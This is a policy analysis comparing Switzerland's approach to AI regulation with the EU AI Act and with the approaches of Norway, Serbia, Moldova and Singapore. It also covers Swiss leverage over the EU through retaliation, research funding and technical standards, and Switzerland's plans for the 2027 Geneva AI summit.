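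The applicant in Munich is also better protected if the software discriminates. German law bans discrimination in hiring on grounds that include ethnic origin, age, disability and religion. Swiss law bans sex discrimination in hiring, but BAKOM describes the country's protection against discrimination by private parties as fragmentary. An applicant in Zurich who suspects that the software marked her down for a foreign name has a weaker case, even if she can find out how it works.

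From December 2027, the AI Act will widen the gap between job applicants in the EU and in Switzerland. Makers will have to check new hiring software for bias, and employers will have to tell applicants when they use it. An applicant in Zurich can't demand either, even if the employer buys software built for the EU market. The planned Swiss law could fairly easily close the gap in information, but it would close the gap in protection against discrimination only if the government chose the ambitious version.

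Zurich and Munich differ least on medical AI. Hospitals in both cities can use the same certified software to read scans, and this will probably remain true once the EU's assessment also covers AI. But if Switzerland admits devices approved outside Europe, as parliament has demanded, a Zurich hospital could buy American software that nobody has checked against the EU's AI requirements.

The hospital's own duties will differ more between Munich and Zurich. In Munich, it will have a deployer's duties under the AI Act. In Zurich, its duties will depend partly on cantonal law, because the cantons are largely responsible for public hospitals. The federal review did not examine cantonal law, and each canton would have to implement the Convention in its own area, so patients in Zurich and Geneva could have different rights.

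Under the EU's AI Act, companies with the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. People in Switzerland usually use the same models, so they benefit from these checks without any action by Switzerland.

However, this protection depends on companies treating both markets alike. A company could offer a model or feature in Switzerland that it withholds from the EU, and no Swiss authority has powers like those of the AI Office. Wenger Vieli warns that Swiss law has hardly any tools against risks that could seriously harm whole societies or economies. None of the subjects announced for the planned law deals specifically with powerful models, though the rules on risk assessment might cover some of their uses.

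Germany also has a clearer enforcement structure. Its parliament adopted a law implementing the AI Act on 11 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Parliament adopted Act for the implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. The German government planned a centre at the Federal Network Agency to advise other authorities on AI and help them interpret the law consistently. In Switzerland, someone who suspects an AI system has treated them unfairly may first have to work out which authority, if any, is responsible.

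### Who wants what

Most of the companies and associations that BAKOM consulted in 2024 were critical of adopting the whole AI Act. They feared bureaucracy and preferred specific changes to existing laws. If Switzerland did regulate, they did not want a "Swiss finish", meaning rules that differed from the EU's or went further. BAKOM stressed, though, that businesses did not all agree, which is unsurprising since exporters and purely domestic companies have different interests.

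The business federation economiesuisse opposed an AI law modelled on the EU's and welcomed the February 2025 decision. It argued that existing laws can already deal with many of the questions AI raises, and it praised the plan to use industry agreements. It also called for a "Swiss way" compatible with the EU. For products, compatibility may eventually require Switzerland to adopt much of the EU-style regulation the federation wants to avoid.

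Swico, the Swiss digital industry association, has taken a similar position on the platform bill. It agreed that Switzerland should not adopt the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, but wanted Switzerland to recognise companies that already comply with that law, so that they don't have to prove compliance twice (Swico, 2026). Switzerland already does something similar by accepting EU certificates for medical devices.

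The industry has also noticed that the EU is now removing some of its rules. Matthias Michel, a Liberal member of the Council of States, asked how Switzerland would respond to the relief the EU's Digital Omnibus offered companies. In a review of the parliamentary session, Swico called the government's answer unsatisfactory. Some of the pressure to keep up with the EU may therefore be pressure for fewer rules.

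Civil society groups have instead pressed the government to do more. In 2024 AlgorithmWatch CH, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, published an appeal from a broad coalition urging the government to act because AI can discriminate. Ratifying the Convention partly meets this demand. But the minimal version would do little about discrimination by employers, landlords or insurers, so these groups have good reason to press for the ambitious one.

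Researchers disagree mainly about how much difference the Convention will make. According to the article from the BFH in Bern, it applies primarily to the state. If the government follows this reading closely, the new law would matter a good deal to people dealing with federal offices, but much less to those applying for a job or a loan.

The government's three stated aims are to support innovation, protect fundamental rights and strengthen public trust in AI. But BAKOM cites a 2024 survey in which people had rather little trust in the state to regulate AI appropriately.

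Parties have not yet had to take a position on a draft, but members of different parties have made proposals in parliament. Marcel Dobler, a Liberal, asked the government in 2023 to remove legal uncertainty and promote innovation. Barbara Gysi, a Social Democrat, proposed giving employees more say over AI at work. German works councils already have a say in the criteria for selecting staff, including criteria an employer draws up with AI.

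About 30 of the 246 members of parliament formed a cross-party group on AI in October 2026, led by Dominik Blunschy of the Centre party. Its supporting organisations are the American software company Salesforce and SwissAI, an association of AI users, according to Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026). Blunschy said that parliament had to understand the technology before deciding on rules for it. The group gives business a convenient way to explain its views to members before the consultation begins, while critics of AI will need another way to reach them.

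Members of all parties have also asked the government to work for international minimum standards for the most powerful models, ahead of an AI summit in Geneva in 2027. In November 2026 the Federal Council recommended rejecting a motion for international rules on severe AI risks, although it partly shared the aim (Inside IT, *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab*, 2026).

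## What do other small non-EU states do about the AI Act?

Norway is on course to adopt the AI Act almost word for word, Serbia and Moldova will have to apply it if they join the EU, and Singapore has no duty to adopt any of it. Switzerland's position has something in common with each of theirs. The states differ in whether they must adopt the Act, how much influence they have over EU rules, whether the EU accepts their product assessments, and how much progress they have made.

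### How an EU law enters the EEA

A new EU law applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein only after the EEA Joint Committee, which represents the three states and the EU, adds it to the EEA Agreement. First the two sides have to agree that the law concerns the single market, or is "EEA-relevant". They then negotiate an adaptation text, which adjusts matters such as the role of EU institutions. If the adjustments are more than technical, the Council of the EU must approve the EU's position before the committee can decide. The committee decides by consensus, and the three states must take a common position. A state that needs its parliament's approval has six months to get it.

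Most of the EEA Joint Committee's work of adding EU acts to the EEA Agreement is routine. It added 557 acts in 2024, according to EFTA's *EEA Joint Committee Annual Report 2024* (2025). But the committee always has a backlog. Stortinget's *Informasjonspakke fra faggruppe på EØS/EU* (2026), a briefing by the Norwegian parliament's staff, counted 595 acts in April 2026 that were in force in the EU but not yet in the EEA Agreement.

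The AI Act is one of the laws not yet incorporated into the EEA Agreement. The Commission did not mark its original proposal as EEA-relevant, but the EU governments did in December 2022, and a Norwegian working group agreed the following autumn. Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens* reproduces the Norwegian ministry's assessment from December 2024. The ministry judged the Act acceptable and wanted to implement it quickly so that Norwegian rules would not diverge from the EU's. Because the Act is an EU regulation, Norway has to adopt the text as it stands, apart from the adaptations.

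One difficulty is that the EEA Agreement doesn't cover police work, criminal justice or border control, so the ministry considered the Act's rules on law enforcement to be outside the agreement. It planned to examine whether those rules might instead fall under the Schengen agreement. The answer would also matter to Switzerland, which has to adopt new Schengen rules too.

The other difficulty is the Commission's exclusive power to supervise general-purpose AI models. In the EEA, the Commission polices the EU states, while the EFTA Surveillance Authority polices the other three. Norway would have trouble accepting fines on its companies from an institution it doesn't belong to. One possible solution is the approach used in financial services, which the Commission also proposed for the EU's regulation on crypto-assets. The EFTA authority takes the binding decisions on firms in the three states,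 generally based on drafts from the EU's supervisors. A similar rule for AI would keep supervision in Norway formally independent, though the content of the decisions would come from Brussels.

In May 2026 ministers from both sides said it was important to add the AI Act to the agreement, but they set no date. The committee moved much faster on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, adding it in July 2018, about two months after it began to apply in the EU.

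### Refusing and delaying

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein can each refuse an EU law, because the Joint Committee needs all of them to agree. But Article 102 of the EEA Agreement makes refusal risky. If the committee can't agree within a set period, normally six months, the part of the agreement that the law affects is suspended after another six months, unless the committee decides otherwise. A state that rejected a new product law could therefore lose market access under the old one. The refusal would also keep the law out of the agreement for the other two states, whose companies might want it.

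Norway came closest to a formal refusal with the EU's third postal directive, which opened the delivery of ordinary letters to competition. The government announced in 2011 that it would not accept the directive, but a new government dropped the objection in 2013, before the EU had suspended anything. Regjeringen's *Arbeidsprogrammet for EU- og EØS-saker 2026* (2026), the Norwegian government's programme for EU affairs, now makes a different complaint, that EU postal rules limit how far the government can cut spending on postal services.

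The EEA states delay EU acts much more often than they refuse them. The list of outstanding acts includes the EU's 2003 rules on genetically modified food and feed. The EEA states have avoided these rules for more than twenty years without rejecting them, so they have somewhat more freedom than the text of the agreement suggests.

The EU dislikes this backlog, and at a meeting in November 2025 Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis called reducing it "not only a legal obligation, but also our mutual interest". The Norwegian government says openly that it is working on the backlog partly to secure the goodwill of the member states, which it needs to join EU initiatives that the EEA Agreement doesn't cover, such as some defence and industrial programmes. So Norway, like Switzerland in 2021, has to reckon with the EU linking one subject to another, although the EEA Agreement gives Norway more protection.

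Delaying adoption would also be a poor way to avoid the AI Act. A country can keep genetically modified maize off its market without affecting its other exports, but a Norwegian software company that sells in the EU has to follow the Act there whether or not Norway has adopted it.

### Norway's AI bill

Norway has prepared more for the AI Act than its legal position suggests. In March 2025 the government announced KI-Norge ("AI Norway"), a national body to promote responsible uses of AI (Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway*, 2025). The government also chose Nkom, the communications regulator, to coordinate supervision and deal with the Commission's AI Office (Eckhoff, *Norges KI-tilsyn*). Other regulators will supervise AI in their own sectors.

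Norway's government published a draft AI act on 30 June 2025 and received close to 150 replies, according to the law firm BAHR's *The EU AI Act*. In the same consultation it asked whether Norway should ratify the Council of Europe's AI Convention, as Universitetet i Oslo's *Høringssvar* (2025), a reply by a group of legal scholars, mentions. The Convention would apply in Norway in addition to the AI Act, whereas Switzerland is using it as the basis for its own law.

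The draft leaves Norway some decisions. The AI Act sets what a maker of hiring software must do, but each state chooses its supervisors and decides to what extent they can fine public authorities. These choices matter much more to people dealing with a Norwegian welfare office than to a company selling software across Europe.

Norway's AI law was supposed to take effect in late summer 2026. In August the government said it hoped to present a bill in spring 2027 instead, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). That timing depends on the negotiations with the EU about adaptations.

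The EU then amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Omnibus is also EEA-relevant, so Norway has to adopt it too. The newsletter writer Teige (2026) reports in *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway* that the government opened a second consultation, on the amendments, on 30 October 2026. Norway is therefore revising its version of the Act before that version has become law. The postponement still helps Norway by giving it more time before the most demanding rules begin.

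Norway has had chances to influence the EU's AI rules but has never had a vote on them. It sent the Commission its position on the original proposal in 2021. In 2024 its digital minister urged companies and experts to answer an EU consultation on general-purpose models, as reported in Digi.no's *Kjøreregler for store KI-modeller*. In June 2026 the national standards body appealed for comments on rules that would shape how AI is used in Europe, but the Norwegian technology sector did not respond, according to Røise (2026) in *Roper varsko om viktig høring*. A small country may not have enough people with the time to use its right to take part.

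### Living with two sets of dates

Until the Joint Committee adds the AI Act to the agreement, Norway is a third country under the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required a company in Hamburg to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, but not a company in Bergen with only Norwegian customers. If the Bergen company's system is used in the EU, the company has to comply there, just like a company in Zurich.

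The more important date is 2 December 2027, when the EU's rules for hiring and credit-scoring software start to apply. If Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have the Act in force by then, a Norwegian provider can sell such software in Germany on the same terms as a German one. Otherwise, the provider will need an authorised representative in the EU. A government that presents a bill in spring 2027 could still meet the date, but only if the negotiations in Brussels finish in time.

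In the meantime, people in Norway have some protection because existing laws on data protection, copyright and crime also apply to AI, as the minister pointed out. Norway applies the GDPR, so a job applicant in Oslo already has stronger rights against fully automated decisions than one in Zurich, even though neither country has an AI law.

Iceland and Liechtenstein depend on the same Joint Committee decision as Norway, and the Act will be a greater burden for them relative to their size. Every state, including Liechtenstein with its roughly 40,000 inhabitants, must have at least one authority that appoints assessment bodies and one that supervises the market. Iceland already struggles to keep up. In November 2024 it was late in writing into national law 2.1% of the EU directives it had agreed to, compared with 1.2% for Norway and 0.6% for Liechtenstein. The AI Act is a regulation, so these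 figures don't measure it directly, but the same few officials will have to implement it.

Liechtenstein belongs to the EEA and also has a customs union with Switzerland. Its voters approved EEA membership in December 1992, a week after Swiss voters had rejected it. To reconcile the two, Liechtenstein lets goods onto its market if they meet either EEA or Swiss rules. If that arrangement extends to AI in products, a shop in Vaduz could sell a machine built only to Swiss requirements, but nobody could resell it in Austria as compliant with EEA rules.

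Once the EEA adopts the Act, Swiss providers that supply an AI system in Norway or Liechtenstein, or send its results there, will face the same consequences as if they had done so in Germany.

### Serbia and Moldova

Serbia is a candidate for EU membership. In its association agreement, in force since 2013, it promised to gradually make its laws compatible with EU law, but the agreement sets no date for AI. The firm deadline is the day a country joins the EU, when the AI Act applies in full unless the country has negotiated a transitional period.

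Serbia set up a working group on an AI law in 2024. Moldova, an EU candidate since 2022, was among the first states to sign the AI Convention in September 2024. Both have a financial reason to continue, because the EU has promised €6 billion in grants and loans to the Western Balkans for 2024 to 2027 and about €1.9 billion to Moldova for 2025 to 2027. The EU pays much of this in instalments as each country completes agreed reforms, and Switzerland has no comparable incentive.

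Data protection law suggests how copying the AI Act might go. Serbia passed a law in 2018 that follows the GDPR closely, but set the maximum fine for a company at two million dinars, about €17,000, a tiny fraction of the GDPR's maximum. A large company could treat that fine as a minor expense, so the similar wording is little evidence of how well the law protects people. Moldova passed a GDPR-style law in 2024 and delayed its application by two years, which gave companies and the regulator time to prepare.

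An AI law would need even more preparation. A data protection regulator can start with complaints from the public, but an authority checking hiring software for bias needs staff who can examine training data and test results, and private companies compete for them.

Candidate countries don't gain recognition by aligning their laws with the EU's either. The EU hasn't given Serbia an adequacy decision, despite its data protection law. For products, the EU offers candidates and other neighbours sector-by-sector agreements to accept each other's conformity assessments, once their laws and testing bodies match the EU's. Israel has such an agreement for medicines. Without one, a medical device maker in Belgrade needs an EU certificate and an EU representative, as Swiss makers have since 2021.

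Serbia and Moldova accept at least as much EU law as Norway will, but have less access and less of a say while they wait to join. This arrangement makes sense only if they eventually become members. A Swiss government that proposed it could not offer voters a future say in EU decisions in return.

### Singapore

Singapore sells far more to its Asian neighbours than to the EU and has no treaty obligation to copy EU law. Since 2019 it has governed AI mainly through voluntary frameworks, though it has added binding rules for specific problems. In 2024, for example, it banned manipulated videos that misrepresent election candidates.

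Singapore's first general framework advised companies on who should be responsible for an AI system, how much human involvement a decision needs and what to tell customers. In 2022 the government added AI Verify, a testing toolkit. Companies use it to run technical tests, such as whether a system treats groups of people differently, to answer questions about their procedures, and to produce a report they can show customers. AI Verify sets no pass mark, so its reports describe a system but do not certify that it is safe or fair.

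The government has also tried to spare companies duplicate work. In 2023 Singapore and the American standards institute NIST published a comparison, or "crosswalk", of AI Verify and NIST's voluntary framework. A company that has done the Singaporean checks can see which parts of the American framework it has already covered.

A similar comparison with the AI Act would have practical value but no legal force. A Singaporean company selling hiring software in Lyon might be able to use its AI Verify records to help fill in the technical file, but it would still need to complete the EU's conformity assessment, register, and appoint a representative.

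Singapore's agreements with the EU don't require the EU to accept Singaporean tests of AI systems. They formed a digital partnership in 2023, and in November 2024 the EU's AI Office agreed to cooperate with Singapore on AI safety. A digital trade agreement, signed in May 2025, makes digital trade easier by limiting rules that force companies to store data locally and by protecting their source code from forced disclosure.

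### Switzerland between Norway and Singapore

| | Must it adopt the AI Act? | Say in EU rules | EU accepts its product assessments | Its own AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein | Yes in practice, through the EEA | Experts take part without a vote | Yes, under laws in the EEA Agreement | Norwegian bill planned for spring 2027 |
| Serbia, Moldova | Yes, by the time they join | No vote before joining | Only with a special agreement | Serbia began work on a law in 2024 |
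| Singapore | No | Public consultations | No general agreement | Mainly voluntary frameworks |
| Switzerland | No, but probably the requirements for machinery under the Swiss-EU package | A right to take part in drafting under the package | In most sectors of the MRA | Consultation on a draft planned for spring 2027 |

The EEA states give up choice over the rules in exchange for access to the EU market, and medical devices show the value of that access. When the EU's new device law took effect in May 2021, Norway applied it as part of the single market and its manufacturers kept selling there. The Norwegian company DNV can certify devices for the whole EU. Switzerland lost EU recognition even though it had copied the same law.

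By joining the EEA, Norway gave up the freedom to write a device law different from the EU's. Switzerland kept that freedom but had not used it, so Norway gives up little in practice where products are concerned. It gives up more under the parts of the AI Act that have little to do with trade. Norway will have to apply the EU's rules to a Norwegian employer that uses AI to screen only Norwegian applicants, while Switzerland can decide for itself what duties a comparable Swiss employer has to its applicants.

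EEA membership doesn't solve every problem for Norway either. More than 400,000 Norwegian jobs depend on the agreement, and two thirds of the country's exports go to the EU. Yet its government says that the difference between being inside and outside the EU has grown, because the EU increasingly mixes single-market rules with trade and security policy. In November 2025 the EU restricted imports of ferroalloys (metals used in steelmaking), including those from Norway and Iceland.

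Singapore's distance from the EU gives it more choice than Switzerland, mainly for economic reasons. Switzerland is legally just as free to leave hiring software to voluntary codes, and a provider from Zurich has the same duties in Lyon as one from Singapore. But fewer of Singapore's companies depend on EU customers, so fewer of them would ask their government to follow EU rules. Switzerland plans to govern hiring software through voluntary codes and a modest law based on the Convention, which is already closer to Singapore's approach than to Norway's. Singapore is a much less useful model for Switzerland on lifts, machines and medical devices, because Swiss manufacturers of these products depend on EU recognition.

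## What can a small state do to influence or resist the EU?

Switzerland has tried to influence or resist the EU by retaliating, by both withholding and making payments, by sending experts to the committees that write technical standards, and by working through other international forums. It has also hoped that European companies and scientists would argue its case in Brussels. Retaliation worked fastest, but only because of a peculiarity in EU financial law.

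### Retaliation over the stock exchange

EU law requires investment firms to trade certain shares on exchanges in the EU, or on foreign exchanges that the Commission recognises as equivalent. In 2019 these included any share that traded somewhere in the EU. Shares in large Swiss companies such as Nestlé traded mostly on SIX, the exchange in Zurich, but about 30% of the trading took place on EU platforms, many of them in London because the United Kingdom was still a member. If SIX lost its recognition, a fund manager in Frankfurt would have to buy Nestlé shares in London instead, and SIX would lose business.

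The Commission let recognition lapse at the end of June 2019 because it wanted progress on the framework agreement. SIX (2019) complained that the EU's own technical authorities had repeatedly judged the Swiss rules equivalent.

The Swiss government had prepared for this in November 2018 with an ordinance requiring foreign exchanges to get recognition from FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, before offering trading in Swiss shares. It reasoned that EU firms could go on trading these shares in Switzerland if the EU had no market in them (Mondaq, 2018). The government activated the measure on 27 June 2019, according to the Federal Department of Finance's *FDF activates protective measure to protect stock exchange infrastructure* (2019). From 1 July, exchanges in the EU could no longer offer Swiss shares. Since the fund manager in Frankfurt could not buy Nestlé in London anymore, EU law no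 longer stopped her from buying it in Zurich.

Swissinfo's *Swiss act to protect Swiss stock exchange* called the plan a "tit-for-tat response". It took business from EU exchanges, but its main purpose was defensive, and it achieved that purpose. Basar (2019), in *Minimal Disruption In Swiss Equity Trading Volumes, So Far*, reported that more than 300 Swiss shares disappeared from EU exchanges, yet total trading in Swiss shares fell only slightly in the first week. Swissinfo's *Swiss stock exchange benefited from EU ban, says SIX president* later reported the president's statement that the exchange had gained market share and that Swiss shares had become much easier to trade there. He had an interest in saying this, but an exchange that suddenly loses its main competitors would be expected to gain business.

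London's platforms returned after Brexit, when Britain dropped the EU's restriction. SIX's *Latest Developments* dates FINMA's recognition of the British exchanges to February 2021. The president of SIX welcomed their return because competition between exchanges is good for customers. The ban therefore probably left investors somewhat worse off while it lasted.

But the ban did not persuade the EU to recognise the Swiss exchanges again. According to the Swiss finance secretariat's page *Measure to protect Swiss stock exchange infrastructure* (SIF, 2025), Switzerland moved the measure into ordinary law in January 2024 because recognition was still missing. Later that year the EU narrowed its trading rule to shares with an identification number from an EEA country, which removed most of the original problem. This change was part of a general reform of the EU's trading rules, not a concession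 to Switzerland. The ban also did not deter the Commission from using recognition as leverage again, which it did with Swiss medical devices two years after the ban began.

The same move would not work for medical devices, because EU law requires a certificate for every hip implant sold in the EU, whether or not anyone sells it elsewhere. Switzerland cannot remove that requirement. It could forbid its manufacturers to export implants, but German hospitals would buy from somebody else. It could reject EU certificates, but then Swiss hospitals would lose many of the products they use. In 2021, Switzerland chose to keep accepting EU certificates.

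Retaliation over AI would be even less useful. If Switzerland stopped a Zurich firm from selling hiring software in Lyon, the firm would lose its French customers to French competitors. If it kept EU software out of Switzerland, EU companies would lose a market of nine million people, but Swiss employers would have fewer products to choose from. Switzerland could decide where Swiss shares traded, and investors who wanted Nestlé had to follow, but it has no comparable control over AI software.

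### Money and the Horizon research programme

The Swiss parliament also tried to use money as leverage. In December 2019 it approved a contribution of CHF 1.3 billion to poorer EU states, but blocked the payments for as long as the EU discriminated against Switzerland. The stock exchange dispute was the main reason. The EU did not restore its recognition of the Swiss stock exchange.

By September 2021 parliament had given up on this approach and released the money. The framework talks had collapsed in May, and many members hoped that paying would get Switzerland back into Horizon Europe, the EU's roughly €95 billion research programme for 2021 to 2027. The Commission regarded the contribution as overdue and kept Switzerland out.

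Non-EU countries can pay to join Horizon on nearly the same terms as EU members, an arrangement called association. Switzerland was associated with the previous programme, but in July 2021 the Commission told the Swiss that they would not be associated with the new one for the time being.

| | Until 2020 | 2021 to 2024 | Since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining an EU research project | Yes, with EU money | Usually, with Swiss money | Yes, with EU money |
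| Leading such a project | Yes | Generally no | Yes |
| European Research Council (ERC) grant at a Swiss university | Yes | Generally no | Yes |

Losing EU money was a smaller problem for Switzerland than losing the chance to compete for ERC grants and lead projects. Parliament had already set aside about CHF 6 billion for taking part in EU research, so the government could pay Swiss partners in EU projects directly, and the Swiss National Science Foundation created replacements for the ERC grants. It was harder to replace the Europe-wide competition that makes an ERC grant prestigious. Scientists who can't lead a project also have less say over what it studies.

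AI researchers faced the same restrictions. A professor at ETH Zurich could join a European project on safe AI but not coordinate it, and a young researcher who wanted an ERC grant had good reason to take a job in Munich. Switzerland was also outside Digital Europe, the EU programme that helps pay for computing and for facilities where companies test AI products.

It is hard to find clear damage to Swiss AI research as a whole. During the exclusion, ETH Zurich and EPFL began the work that led to the language model Apertus, using a Swiss supercomputer and mainly Swiss money. They might have done more with full access to European partners, but no one can measure that. Only large, well-funded institutions could replace so much on their own, so a poorer small state would probably have suffered more.

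The EU has used access to its research programmes as leverage against Switzerland more than once, with some success. After Swiss voters backed limits on immigration in February 2014, the government declined to sign a protocol extending free movement to Croatia, and the EU restricted Swiss access to the previous Horizon programme. Switzerland ratified the protocol in December 2016 and regained full access two weeks later. After 2021, universities were among the most persistent supporters of a new agreement with the EU, though exporters and the energy industry wanted one too.

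Switzerland's return to Horizon closely followed the progress of the negotiations. The Commission opened some grants to researchers in Switzerland when talks on the Swiss-EU package began in March 2024, and nearly all grants from January 2025, just after the talks had ended. The two sides signed the agreement on EU programmes in November 2025. An early benefit for AI came that October, when the EU's supercomputing partnership chose Switzerland as one of 13 places for an "AI factory antenna", which helps companies and researchers use European supercomputers.

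The EU will soon have this leverage again. The current programmes end in 2027, and Switzerland will have to agree terms for their successors around the time its voters decide on the package.

### Writing the technical standards

Swiss experts have a better chance of influencing EU rules in the organisations that write technical standards, because Switzerland is a full member there. CEN and CENELEC, which are writing the standards for the AI Act, are not EU institutions. Their members are the standards bodies of 34 countries: the 27 EU states, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland, the United Kingdom, Turkey, Serbia and North Macedonia. The Swiss Association for Standardization (SNV) represents Switzerland in CEN, and the electrical association Electrosuisse represents it in CENELEC.

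A joint committee of the two organisations handles AI. Each national body gathers comments from companies, universities and others at home, and can send experts to the working groups that write the drafts and try to reach consensus on them. The national bodies then comment on the draft and vote. A standard normally passes if at least 55% of the votes are in favour and the countries casting them have at least 65% of the population of all those voting. If every member votes, Switzerland has one vote in 34 and roughly 1.4% of the population.

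Even this small vote may not count for AI standards. Since 2023, an EU regulation has allowed only national standards bodies notified by EU and EEA states to take the main decisions on standards the Commission requests. The EU was mainly concerned about ETSI, a third standards organisation, where companies, many of them from outside Europe, vote directly. But the wording also appears to deny the Swiss body a decisive vote on whether to accept a request or adopt the finished standard. Norway's body keeps its vote because Norway is in the EEA.

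The seats in the working groups therefore matter more than the votes. They give Swiss engineers a kind of influence that Swiss ministers don't have when the EU negotiates a law. A group might, for example, have to decide how to measure the accuracy of software that reads lung scans, including which errors count, how many scans to test and which patients they should come from. A Swiss engineer who proposes a practical method may convince the others, and companies across Europe could then use it for years.

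But taking part in standards work is expensive. Meetings go on for years, and employers usually pay for their experts' time. A company with 30 employees in Bern can hardly spare one expert, while a large American or German company can send several. The Swiss foreign ministry (EDA) recognised early that this work was important. Its report *Künstliche Intelligenz und internationales Regelwerk*, which the government commissioned in December 2019, covers closer cooperation with standards organisations and better coordination of Swiss positions in international bodies.

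The Commission also limits what any expert can achieve. It decides which subjects the standards must cover, when they are due and whether to cite the finished versions in the Official Journal. If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". Swiss experts can influence how a company proves that its software is accurate enough, but not whether the law requires that proof.

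Switzerland can also try to influence EU rules through international standards, though less directly. It has one vote, like every other participating country, on the AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main global standards organisations. The EU can adopt their standards as European ones, but it doesn't have to. For example, ISO and IEC published a standard for managing AI in 2023, but the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC wrote a separate one. They did so because the international standard mainly helps organisations achieve their own goals, whereas the AI Act is about risks to other people.

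### Consultations and expert groups

Anyone, including a Swiss company or ministry, can answer a public consultation by the Commission. Non-EU experts can sometimes also help lead the drafting of EU documents. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups. A well-known scientist from Lausanne could have played a similar role without any treaty.

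Switzerland has no seat on the AI Board, where the member states coordinate how they apply the Act. The Swiss-EU package would let Swiss experts take part in drafting laws in the areas it covers, which include machinery but not hiring software or general-purpose models. For the latter two, Switzerland would still depend on open consultations, and it is rarely possible to tell whether a response changed anything.

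### The AI Convention

Switzerland had more influence on the Council of Europe's AI Convention than it could have had on the AI Act. Thomas Schneider of the Swiss communications office chaired the negotiations, and CADE's *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* calls the country "instrumental in drafting this treaty". A chair can propose compromises and decide when a text is ready, but must win over parties that disagree. These included the EU, which wanted the treaty to fit its AI Act, and the United States, which wanted lighter obligations for companies.

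The Convention suits Switzerland well. Schneider (2026), in *From New Delhi to Geneva*, praised it for leaving states "enough leeway" to fit its principles into their own legal traditions. The Swiss government is using that leeway to avoid a general AI law. Larger states outside the EU also wanted the leeway, so it is unclear how much of it came from Swiss diplomacy.

Schneider also argued for the Swiss approach by comparing AI to engines, which countries govern through thousands of technical, legal and social rules for different machines and uses. Rules for aeroplanes are more alike around the world than rules for cars, because people use cars locally. By the same reasoning, Switzerland could follow international rules for AI in exported products and write its own for AI used in a cantonal welfare office. The comparison works less well for general-purpose models, since hospitals, schools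 and banks in dozens of countries may use the same model.

The Convention doesn't reduce what the EU requires of Swiss exporters. It helps Switzerland mainly at home, because the government can refuse to copy the AI Act and still point to an international treaty that it helped write and that the EU has signed.

### The Geneva summit

On 21 and 22 June 2027 Geneva will host the next of the global AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The Federal Council announced in *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) that it was interested in hosting the summit. *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of internal papers by two ministries, UVEK and EDA, explains why. The ministries wanted to advertise Switzerland as a place for AI research and business, present it as a bridge-builder between rival powers, and protect Geneva's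 position as a centre of diplomacy. They worried that UN headquarters wanted to move digital policy to New York, and that Gulf and European countries were trying to attract international organisations.

The papers also describe how Switzerland competed to host a summit. The summits have no formal procedure for choosing a host, but the current host has a say in choosing the next. Swiss officials therefore approached India, host of the February 2026 summit, as early as December 2024. They co-chaired working groups for the Indian summit, planned a joint event at the World Economic Forum and sought support from other countries, since Switzerland had rivals. In February 2026, when the Swiss president met Prime Minister Narendra Modi in New Delhi, India agreed to Switzerland as the next host.

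Switzerland planned to host the 2027 Geneva AI summit cheaply. The ministries proposed a meeting of ministers because extra security for heads of government would cost millions of francs. They budgeted about CHF 5 million, compared with the CHF 43 million they say Britain spent. They expected sponsors to provide about CHF 2 million and offered those giving at least CHF 250,000 a place on a panel in the official programme. The cost has since risen to about CHF 6 million, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), which also says that sponsors will not influence the official agenda or the political results. But a place on a panel still gives companies a platform that most civil society groups can't afford.

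The government chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the project. The summit's priorities are prosperity for all and the trustworthy, safe use of AI.

Albert Rösti, the federal councillor responsible for communications, wants few international rules on AI. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports that at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI governance, in Geneva on 6 July 2026, he called for a process that also involves companies, researchers and civil society. Two days later he said that international governance of AI was positive if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). Corriere del Ticino's *IA* (2026) summarises his request to the UN as essential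 rules that don't slow innovation. La Télé's *Rösti veut que le sommet sur l’IA cadre le débat en Suisse* (2026) reports that in September he said the AI summit's first aim was to make Switzerland attractive to AI companies and its second was to make progress in international cooperation.

Many members of parliament want more. *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) reported that by October, National Council members from all parliamentary groups were asking the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit. Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 co-signatories went further with a motion for the government to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty, as ambitious as possible, to control severe risks from the most powerful AI systems. Inside IT reported that in November the government recommended rejecting the motion, although it partly shared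 the aim.

That answer fits what Swiss officials had said before. A binding treaty would go well beyond Rösti's minimal rules. Campaigning for one would also be awkward for a host that wants to mediate, and Schneider had promised in New Delhi that the Swiss would "only be the facilitators". It could have kept important governments away too, since the United States and Britain had refused to sign even the non-binding declaration of the 2025 Paris summit. But a host that avoids every contested proposal may end up with a declaration that changes nothing.

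The government has been more open to a separate motion, backed by members of every parliamentary group, that asks for an ambitious summit and funding for it. Gerhard Andrey, a Green politician who supports the motion, writes that the government hesitated at first but now recommends accepting it. In *Parldigi direkt*, Andrey (2026) calls for an international basis for dealing with extreme risks and for independent testing of models that companies now largely test themselves. He suggests that Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity could do this testing, and that Geneva could become for AI what Basel is for banks.

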